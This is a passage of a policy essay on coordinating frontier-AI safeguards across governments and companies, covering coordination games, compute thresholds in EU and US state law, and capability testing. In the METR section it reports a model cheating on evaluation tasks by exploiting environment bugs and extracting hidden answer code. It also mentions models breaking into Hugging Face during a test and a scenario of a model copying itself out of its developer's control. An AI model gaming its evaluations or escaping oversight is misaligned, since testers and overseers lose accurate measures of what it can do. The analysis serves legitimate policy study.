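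The direction of the unravelling also depends on the payoffs. A government whose reading falls at the line is about half sure that the other will act, so the line rises only if governments need to be more than half sure before acting. If a government that acted alone got 1.5, each would need to be only one-third sure, and the same doubt would push the line down. A government that read 69 would act, because it would see a one-half chance that the other had read 70 and would act too. Cooperation would then spread to every model that was not plainly harmless. In this game, any payoff above 1 for the lone government has that effect. Two governments worried about unravelling might therefore do better to promise compensation to whichever of them acts alone than to spend another year improving their measurements.

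Some models may also be so dangerous that a government would keep them off its market whatever its partner did. If that is true of every reading from 95 up, the line goes no higher than 95. A government that reads 94 is still only half sure that the other will keep the model off its market, so it doesn't do so itself. The worst models would still have a safeguard, but the governments would lose cooperation on all the models from 70 to 94.

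The argument also assumes that scores are evenly spread, which is false for the invented models. None of the original six scores between 55 and 74. If both governments know this, and their readings differ by only a point, neither will ever see a 69, 70 or 71. Neither will ever be only half sure how the other will classify a model, so a line at 70 works. Doubts about harmless models can't spread upwards either, because there are no models in the gap.

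A gap like this is useful only while it is wider than the likely difference between the two readings. W, which scores 62, has already narrowed it from 19 points to 12. More models will probably narrow it further, and a developer who wants to avoid the safeguard has a reason to aim for 69.

### Announcing the verdicts

A and B could avoid most of this by publicly telling each other which models they will hold back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives an example of why doing this in public matters. Every student in a class knows that the teacher will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. When one of them says it out loud to the class, each student learns that the others know too.

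Suppose A and B publish a joint list of models that they will keep off their markets, and V is on it. A no longer has to guess whether B's laboratory got a 78 or an 80. A doesn't even need to know that B uses a cyber test, and B doesn't need to know that A made an exception to its compute rule to add V. The list gives them knowledge *in sensu diviso*, which is enough for the two-thirds condition if they trust each other to act on it. This is the best argument so far for the view that governments only need to agree on which models are covered.

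The list doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. Suppose A can send B one message about V, with a 1 percent chance of failure, and B can't reply. If each expects the other to act on a message, A is 99 percent sure that B will act, so A applies the safeguard. If B gets the message, it knows A will act, so it does too. Cooperation fails only 1 percent of the time. A and B do much better than the governments whose computers confirm everything, because neither is waiting for another reply. A rule that a notice takes effect once published, whether or not anyone confirms it, may therefore be better than one that requires acknowledgements.

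With more than two governments, it matters which of them meet together. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to groups of players who meet publicly but never all together. If A meets B on Monday and B meets C on Tuesday, each pair may reach a firm understanding about V, but the three may still lack the common knowledge that one joint meeting would have given them.

A promise to apply the safeguard is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a government that secretly plans to hold back would make the same promise as an honest one. It gets 3 instead of 2 if its partner goes ahead. If A believes B, though, A has no reason to cheat, since it gets 4 by applying the safeguard and only 3 by holding back. A promise can support cooperation that both sides already half expect, but it probably can't create trust between governments that have none.

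### Exchanging plans

Even a list that both sides believe may not specify what each will do about the models on it. The *p* in the two-thirds condition is the chance that B will apply the safeguard, not the chance that it will class V as frontier. Suppose A is 90 percent sure that B will cover V, and 70 percent sure that B will keep V off the market if it covers V. Then *p* is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 percent, which is below two-thirds, so A does not apply the safeguard. If A learned enough about B's plans to raise the 70 percent to 80, *p* would be 72 percent, and A would apply it.

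Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes that companies, regulators and operators of critical infrastructure exchange this kind of information in advance. They would disclose which capability levels trigger stronger safeguards, how they would reach a decision after a trigger, and what they would then do. Otherwise, he argues, they will have the critical conversations for the first time during a crisis, or act without knowing how the others are thinking.

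Mengesha's main proposal is a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, for example one in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself. Each participant would file an "if-then" plan that states what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it has set aside. The authority would look for gaps and incompatible plans, and could share sensitive plans only with those who need them. Mengesha says that standardised, dated filings would create common knowledge and discourage cheap talk, meaning promises that participants can make without risking anything. Participants might also post a bond, which they would lose if their trigger was met and they did nothing. In the game, a large enough bond would make it costly for B to promise the safeguard and then hold back.

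His evidence that doubt about others destroys cooperation comes from experiments in which people contribute money to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. When the players didn't know where the catastrophic threshold lay, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. The experiments only partly match the case of A and B, who are unsure about each other's readings. The players were unsure about nature, and none of them was applying a different definition from the others.

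The proposal partly supports both sides of the argument about definitions. Mengesha thinks uniform global standards are unrealistic at present levels of mistrust, and recommends procedures that are compatible but not identical, starting within single countries or between two. Participants could keep their own thresholds and still file useful plans, but they would all respond to the same written scenarios in a standard format. He cites as one precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard classification of nuclear incidents, which saves people from renegotiating what words mean during an emergency. But he thinks AI will be harder to standardise, because its harms have less clear boundaries than nuclear accidents or disease outbreaks.

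Mengesha concedes that organisations may file plans they can't or don't intend to carry out, and that a tidy registry could give everyone false confidence. Companies also have a reason to stay vague, because it helps them bargain with regulators and competitors. He would accept these flaws to start early, and thinks a minimal version needs little more than some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises.

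Conditional plans may not ensure that either party acts. If A files a plan to apply the safeguard to V as long as B does, and B files the same plan about A, they keep their word whether both apply it or neither does. Mengesha mentions a proposal by Anthropic under which a developer could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a capability threshold without them. He regards it as a relaxation of commitments. To ensure that both act, A and B would have to add something to their plans, such as a date on which both apply the safeguard or a promise by one of them to go first.

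## Does a published compute threshold settle which models are covered?

If A and B both publish a rule that covers every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, each should be able to tell how the other will classify P by comparing P's training compute with the threshold. The European Union and three American states have published rules of this kind, and the three states' rules share most of their wording. But the laws differ on how to count the operations.

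### The four laws

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly those at least as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. The duties listed in the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include evaluating the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping it secure. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

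California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets the threshold ten times higher. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a foundation model counts as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and calculations with whole numbers count as well as floating-point ones. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition.

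All three states put heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The EU's systemic-risk duties have no revenue threshold.

| Training compute of a general-purpose model | EU | The three states, if the developer's revenue is $500 million or less | The three states, if it is above $500 million |
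|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^23 and up to 10^25 FLOP | ordinary duties, such as technical documentation | no duties | no duties |
| Above 10^25 and up to 10^26 FLOP | systemic-risk duties | no duties | no duties |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | systemic-risk duties | transparency report and incident reports | also a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |

California's law already applies, and the other two laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year, but the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed its first chamber delays the audits and the safety frameworks until 2028.

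The EU's threshold would cover all eight invented models except U, while the states would cover only P, Q, R and W. Real models also fall between the two thresholds. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating its threshold. Only a handful exceed 10^26 FLOP, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

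### How New York came to use California's definition

New York started with its own definition of a frontier model. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as one if its compute cost more than $5 million. In distillation, a developer uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A company was a large developer if it had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute in total.

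Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it substantially, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and defines a frontier model almost word for word as California does, without the original's cost conditions and distillation clause.

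How much this changed depends partly on the price of chips. The Commission's guidelines give the H100, a widely used AI chip, a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and assume that training uses half of it. At that rate, a chip does 1.78 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours. At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour, this costs $112 million, so every model above California's line would have met New York's cost condition too. At $1.50 an hour, it costs $84 million, and the cost reaches $100 million at 1.19 × 10^26 operations. At either price, the two definitions would have covered nearly the same models, leaving aside distilled ones.

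The tests for a large company differ more. A start-up that had spent $150 million on compute and had almost no revenue could have counted as large under the original text but doesn't under the amended one. The biggest AI companies spend heavily on compute and have revenue well above $500 million, so both versions probably cover them.

New York therefore replaced a definition that may have covered much the same companies as California's. This is some evidence that legislators value a shared text for its own sake, because a state that cared only about which companies were covered would have had little reason to change. But the evidence is fairly weak, because some legislators may have wanted California's duties more than its definition. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out that the amendment replaced much of the rest of the law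 too.

The states also don't depend on each other the way A and B do. New York can enforce its law even if California repeals its own, so neither has to fear acting alone. The shared wording probably helps developers most, since they can classify a model once instead of three times. That is a good reason to share a definition, but it doesn't show that governments need one to keep a joint promise.

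Two definitions can use the same thresholds and still cover different models. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* at a compute cost above $100 million, whereas New York's original definition required both. The Illinois definition would cover a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations and cost $110 million, but New York's would not.

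The three state laws differ slightly on when a company becomes covered. In California and New York, a company counts as a frontier developer once it has started a training run and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold. The Illinois definition doesn't include intent. A company in the second week of a run that it expects to reach 2 × 10^26 operations therefore has a better argument in Illinois that the law doesn't apply to it yet.

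The definitions could also diverge. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them, starting by 1 January 2027, and must follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. New York's agency will start recommending changes to its own law in 2028, and Illinois's in 2029. None of the three laws requires the legislatures to adopt changes together. If California raised its threshold to 2 × 10^26 and the other two states didn't, the states would disagree about whether R and W are covered.

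### Which operations count

In all three states, the compute total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and developers train it to do more of what scored well.

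The European Commission provides much more detail. Its general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and it gives examples of what to include and exclude.

| Use of compute | The Commission's guidelines | The states' counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | count | count |
| Generating synthetic training data that the developer keeps private | count | no specific rule |
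| Training a reward model | leave out | no specific rule |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | leave out | no specific rule |
| Testing the model for dangerous abilities | leave out | no specific rule |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | leave out | no specific rule |

Synthetic data is text or other material generated by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. In the states, a lawyer could argue that the compute for generating samples is part of the training run or only preparation for it.

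Reward models, which are separate models that score the main model's answers during reinforcement learning, raise a similar problem. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train them, but the states count the "computing for" reinforcement learning, which might well include that compute.

Distillation makes the largest difference. A developer might use 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model that it never releases, then 2 × 10^25 to train a small model to imitate it. The Commission's rule doesn't count the 3 × 10^26 toward the small model's total. New York's original definition had a clause on distilled models, but none of the three state laws has one now.

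A model also has to be general before any of these totals matter. The Commission's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech, which is not a general-purpose model even though it is well over the 10^23 line. The EU looks at whether a model "displays significant generality", while the states ask, among other things, whether it was "designed for generality of output". A model designed for chemistry that turned out to be good at many other things might meet the EU's condition but not the states'.

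The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer can at least predict how the regulator will count. New York's agency can write its own regulations and could use them to fill some of the gaps.

### A worked example

Developers often estimate training compute with a simple formula:

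training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model trains on. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Suppose a new invented model, X, uses 4 × 10^11 parameters for each token and trains on 3.5 × 10^13 tokens. Then

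6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The developer then uses another 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.14 × 10^26. Suppose half of this later compute goes to training reward models. That share is probably high, but it makes the effect of the counting rule easy to see.

| What a party counts | Total for X | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
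| The original training run only | 8.4 × 10^25 | no |
| The original run and all later training | 1.14 × 10^26 | yes |
| The same, but without training the reward models | 9.9 × 10^25 | no |

Governments could publish the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP, have the same accurate records from the developer, and still disagree about whether a model is covered. If one government counted only the compute from the original training run and another counted all the compute used to develop the model, a promise to test every model above 10^26 FLOP would cover different models in each country, although both governments would probably think they had adopted the same definition.

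None of these choices affects X's status in the EU, since every total is far above 10^25. Counting rules matter only for models near a threshold. For P, which used 4 × 10^26 FLOP, a party would have to leave out three-quarters of the compute to bring it down to the states' threshold.

Two parties that use the same counting rule may still get different totals. The European Commission accepts any method of estimation as long as the developer judges the result accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. If a developer reports 1.14 × 10^26, the true total could be anywhere from about 8.0 × 10^25 to 1.48 × 10^26. Under that margin, any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^26 leaves open whether the model exceeded 10^26. The state laws don't specify a margin of error or a method of estimation.

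The formula is easy to misuse. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If X has 2 × 10^12 parameters in total, putting that number into the formula would give 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP for the original run, five times the correct figure. The Commission's version of the formula does use the total number of parameters, but it applies to "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. An official who overlooked the word "dense" could put X well over the states' line.

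A developer can also estimate compute from its chips, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they used. Suppose X's original run took 25,000 chips 80 days, each chip had a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and the developer estimates that they averaged 50 percent of it. The result is 8.64 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 8.4 × 10^25 from the formula. If the developer estimated 60 percent instead, it would get 1.04 × 10^26, and X would be over the threshold even without counting any later training.

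The two methods can also give different totals because chips often repeat a calculation instead of storing its result, to save memory. The Commission allows developers to leave out these repeats, but a developer that estimates compute from chip usage may include them without noticing.

### When another company changes the model

Suppose another company, the modifier, gets a copy of X after the original run and does the 3 × 10^25 FLOP of later training itself. If the original run counts toward the total, the modified model's training compute is again 1.14 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither company has used more than 10^26 FLOP.

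California's law doesn't make clear who, if anyone, is the frontier developer. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. Read literally, this excludes the modifier, who used only 3 × 10^25 operations, so the model could be a frontier model without having a frontier developer. A regulator might instead read the counting rule as adding the original run's compute to the modifier's. The modifier would then be covered, even though someone else used more than 70 percent of the total.

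New York's wording raises the same problem. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers. This should reassure most business customers, but the word "only" limits the exclusion to companies that do nothing beyond these activities.

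The European Commission will generally treat a modifier as the provider of the new model if the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. A third of X's 8.4 × 10^25 is 2.8 × 10^25, so a modifier that used 3 × 10^25 is just over the threshold. It then has to meet the systemic-risk duties, because X was already classed as a systemic-risk model. If it had used 2.7 × 10^25, it would normally have had none of these duties.

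If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the threshold for a model with systemic risk falls to a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A modifier that used 10^25 FLOP on X would be under the threshold if it knew X's compute and over it if it didn't. Modifiers therefore have a reason to ask for the figure, but the original developer may not want to share it.

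It can also be unclear how many models there are. Suppose X's own developer made three specialised versions, spending 10^25 FLOP on each. The Commission treats later development by the same company as part of the same model's life, so it might add all three versions to the original run, for a total of 1.14 × 10^26. The states' wording seems to fit counting each version separately with the original run, at 9.4 × 10^25 each. Neither text addresses this example directly, but two parties that both set a threshold of 10^26 could easily disagree about whether the versions are covered.

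### Figures that outsiders can't see

Developers have to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The notice should include the estimated compute to two significant figures and an explanation of the method. That information goes to the regulator, not the public.

The states require even less disclosure. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a transparency report must include the model's release date, languages, output types and intended uses, but not its training compute. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. These lists will name companies, so readers won't be able to tell from them which of a company's models are above the compute threshold.

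Transparency reports may help identify the covered models, since a company must publish one for every new frontier model it releases. But a company can include the required details in documentation it publishes anyway, and it may publish similar documentation for models the law doesn't cover. A model without a report may be below the threshold, or its developer may have broken the law.

The companies behind the leading closed models of 2026 (those whose weights are not public) have generally not disclosed how much compute they used. Outsiders who use the formula usually have to guess both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Suppose an outsider thinks a model has between 2 × 10^11 and 6 × 10^11 active parameters and was trained on between 2 × 10^13 and 5 × 10^13 tokens. The formula then gives between 2.4 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The outsider can be fairly confident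 that the model is above the EU's threshold, but can't tell whether it is above the states'.

So a rule can be public while the set of models it covers is partly hidden. This matters less if all the governments get their compute estimates from the developer. If a company gave A and B the same estimate for X, and both used the same counting rule, they would agree on whether X is covered even if the estimate was wrong. But they would have to trust the company, which may have a reason to keep its estimate just below the threshold.

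California's legislators seem to have recognized part of this problem. When the Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year, it must consider whether outsiders can verify which models are covered, how simple the definitions are to apply, and whether a developer can tell before training starts that it will be covered. Training compute meets the last two criteria fairly well, but outsiders will struggle to verify it as long as companies keep their figures private.

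## Do capability tests give different parties the same verdict?

Outsiders can rarely find out how much compute went into a model, but once it is on sale they can test it themselves. If A and B both had access to P, each could run the same cyber test on it without having to trust the developer's records. Their verdicts could still differ, because the score depends on how they run the test. They might also disagree about whether "capable" means better than rival models or able to do a particular kind of harm.

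### Comparing a model with its rivals

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), defines frontier AI as versatile, very capable models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read strictly, this covers very few models, because a model slightly behind the best one doesn't match it. The companies probably didn't mean that, but the definition includes no margin, so a signatory whose best model was slightly behind could claim in good faith that it had no frontier models.

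The other two relative definitions, from the Frontier Model Forum and *Frontier AI Auditing*, each allow a margin of about a year. According to its *Our mission*, the Forum uses its definition for membership and made it broader than the current state of the art so that more organisations could contribute.

These two definitions could give different verdicts on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026. In April 2026, Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities. Suppose Sol does worse than Mythos Preview but beats every other model that was in wide use by May 2026, and someone asks in May 2027 whether Sol is still a frontier model.

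| Definition | What it compares Sol with in May 2027 | Is Sol covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | models in wide use for at least a year, which leaves out Mythos Preview | yes |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | the best performance of a year earlier, which includes Mythos Preview | no |

The second verdict assumes that a model with restricted access counts towards the state of the art. If it does, Anthropic's decision to restrict its own model changes the status of OpenAI's model under the Forum's definition but not under the other definition.

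The example is fairly realistic. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos on one measure of coding ability. Matching Opus 4.6, an earlier model in wide use, wouldn't be enough for the Forum, so Sol would have to beat it on other tests.

The size of a one-year margin also depends on how fast the field is moving. If the best score on a benchmark rises from 60 to 80 in a year, a model needs only 60 to be within a year of the leader, but if the best score rises from 78 to 80, it needs 78. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope and that a sudden acceleration would leave many.

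A model can therefore stop being "frontier" without becoming safer. If P can break into company networks today, it will still be able to when it is two years behind the best model. Relative definitions also require information about other developers' models. A developer can't tell from its own test results whether its model is within a year of the best, and may not be able to tell at all if the best model is private.

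### Naming a dangerous ability

A threshold based on a dangerous ability doesn't move when a rival releases a better model. The companies in Seoul promised to set broadly similar thresholds, beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each company sets its own, with input from its home government where appropriate. It may base them on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, so two signatories may measure different things. At the same summit, 27 governments agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government.

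OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, uses two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two ways a model can reach Critical for cyber attacks. It can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal.

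Two careful testers could disagree about several of these words. If a model broke into 6 of 30 hardened systems, one tester might call that "many" and the other might not. If somebody restarted the model once after a crash, the testers might disagree about whether it had worked without human intervention. OpenAI's plain-language version, in *Path to Astra*, refers to a model that works "without a person guiding each step", which sounds slightly looser, and adds the condition that the model has the right tools and access.

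OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* describes cyber risk differently again, as the risk that a model could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to get started. A model that turned amateurs into competent hackers but needed their help at every step would fit this description and might still fall short of Critical. The two documents may well have different purposes, but a government that wanted to adopt OpenAI's definition of dangerous cyber ability would have to choose between them.

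### The software around the model

Even a precise threshold leaves the tester with decisions to make. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of turn-based games without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Humans can solve all of the games. Testers could face similar decisions with a test of dangerous abilities, which ARC-AGI-3 is not.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in one setup and 99.9 percent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference came mostly from the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game and determines what it can carry over from one turn to the next. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has a Standard harness that works the same way for every company's models and lets a model choose which notes to carry forward. Its Provider Adapter harness uses memory features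 that the model's developer designed, which for Astra means keeping its hidden reasoning between requests and condensing long conversations.

ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
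| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If two governments set a threshold of 80 percent but used different harnesses, they would disagree about Astra at every setting. With a threshold of 50 percent, they would agree at the three highest settings and disagree at the other three. Astra's best scores in the two harnesses differ by 37 points, while in the earlier game of noisy scores, a one-point difference between A's and B's readings was enough to cause problems near the threshold.

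Relative definitions have the same problem, because a model's rank can depend on the harness used to test it. After Astra's launch, many people compared its 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, while Astra's didn't. The Next Web admits that it had made the same comparison in its own coverage. Astra is ahead of Sol even when both are tested on the same harness. But a rival that scored 80 percent on the Standard harness would rank above Astra if Astra's Standard score were used, and below it if the 99.9 percent were used.

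Both of Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize treats one as a measure of how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the other as a measure of how well a model does with its developer's own features. It now reports both with labels. A rule about danger should probably use the higher score, since an attacker would use the best harness available. But nobody knows what the best possible harness is. ARC Prize also tried a third one that let Astra write and run code, and Astra built its own maps, search programs and planners for the games. If someone finds a better harness, a model could cross a threshold without having changed.

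### When the model cheats

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had more trouble with scoring. It gives models over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. From the results it estimates each model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. Length here means how long the task would take a person, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

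GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often on these tasks, at a higher detected rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's ability depended on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

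| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model tries ten tasks that would each take a person eight hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. If the tester counts cheating as failure, the model's success rate is 40 percent, so eight-hour tasks are beyond its 50 percent horizon. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80 percent. If the tester drops the four cheating attempts, the rate is 4 out of 6, or 67 percent. The model would therefore miss an eight-hour threshold under the first rule and meet it under the other two.

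A threshold of 24 hours would cover Sol under two of the three treatments. A threshold of 100 hours would cover it only if cheating counted as success. Two laboratories using METR's usual method could still disagree about whether Sol met a 24-hour threshold, because 24 is well inside the interval from 5 to 40 hours. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so the laboratories would have to use the same prompts and wording.

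How to score cheating depends on what the threshold is for. An employer who wants working software has good reason to count it as failure. But a government worried about hacking might decide that a model that finds and exploits bugs in its own test has the ability it is looking for. It could hardly treat those attempts as evidence that the model is weak. Counting them as ordinary successes would also be wrong, because finding a leaked answer doesn't show that the model could have done a week of programming itself.

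METR considers none of the three figures robust, but it still judged that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art. So a poor measurement doesn't always prevent a verdict, at least when the model is far from the threshold.

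This is also a case of an outside party applying a company's published rule, but the evidence is weaker because METR was not fully independent. OpenAI supplied some of the data, and its communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Mythos Preview and Astra

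Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 over cybersecurity concerns, and OpenAI did the same with Astra in September. The two companies seem at first to have agreed, despite having separate definitions.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all of the model's agentic uses for risky actions. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. Two days later it released Astra to a limited set of organisations and said that all subscribers to its Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans would get it over the following days.

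The companies' verdicts don't count as agreement, because OpenAI applied its threshold to Astra and Anthropic made its decision about Mythos Preview. Neither OpenAI's classification of Astra as its first Critical model nor Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview shows whether Mythos Preview would have met OpenAI's definition. To find out whether the two companies' rules cover the same models, somebody would have to apply both rules to at least one model, and preferably to several near the threshold.

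The two companies acted alike only to a limited extent. Both started with a small group of users, but OpenAI planned to open Astra to millions of customers within days. OpenAI also said that a Critical model needs stronger safeguards, so those customers may not have got all of Astra's hacking ability. The other company limited who could use its model, while OpenAI soon relied more on limiting what most users could do with Astra. Both could be sensible responses to the same worry, but a joint promise to restrict access to dangerous models would still have to specify which kind of restriction it required.

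Anthropic also acted four months before OpenAI's announcement about Astra, so it can't have been relying on that decision. A company may restrict its own model to avoid blame for an attack, whatever its competitors do. The two companies may not have been coordinating, so their decisions are weak evidence that companies can coordinate without a shared definition.

Parties with the same threshold can also disagree about when to act, as the 25 days between OpenAI's two announcements show. OpenAI began to act when it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. Another company might have waited until it was confident, and done nothing for most of August. So a written definition needs to specify both what the evidence must show and how strong it must be.

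### Should each company set its own threshold?

The main argument for separate thresholds is that nobody knows yet where they should be. The companies in Seoul reserved the right to change their approaches as the science developed, as long as they explained the changes publicly. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, when its models were far below these thresholds. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the framework by August 2026. (Hugging Face hosts AI models, and other OpenAI models had broken into it during a test.) OpenAI would presumably have moved more slowly if it had needed the consent of fifteen other companies for each revision.

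Separate thresholds also protect against a shared mistake. If every company had adopted the same test in 2023 and it missed an important ability, they would all have missed it. With different tests, one of them might have noticed. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a metric that works today may not work as well in a year and recommends that any official threshold be easy to change, though it doesn't argue for separate company thresholds.

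A company that is free to revise its threshold can raise it just as its model gets close, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company has learned something or wants to release the model. They may not be able to check the original threshold either. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that companies often set very high levels for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about how well their safeguards work. This is partly why outside assessors mostly measure what models can do and seldom verify companies' specific claims.

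OpenAI has complained that companies can't compare their standards, and its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for shared ones in *People must remain in control of the future*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost". OpenAI is in the position of government A in the two-thirds game, which would like to apply the safeguard but can't tell what B will do. It also has an interest in shared standards, since a company that has just paused would benefit if its competitors had to pause too. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports OpenAI's argument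 that common standards would keep developers who put safety first from losing out.

A fairly easy improvement would be to have an outside evaluator apply each company's published thresholds to the other companies' models. If Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of Critical, and Astra met Anthropic's definition of the capabilities that worried it in Mythos Preview, the companies would know that their rules gave the same result for those two models. They could keep their own thresholds, but they would have to give the evaluator a lot of access.

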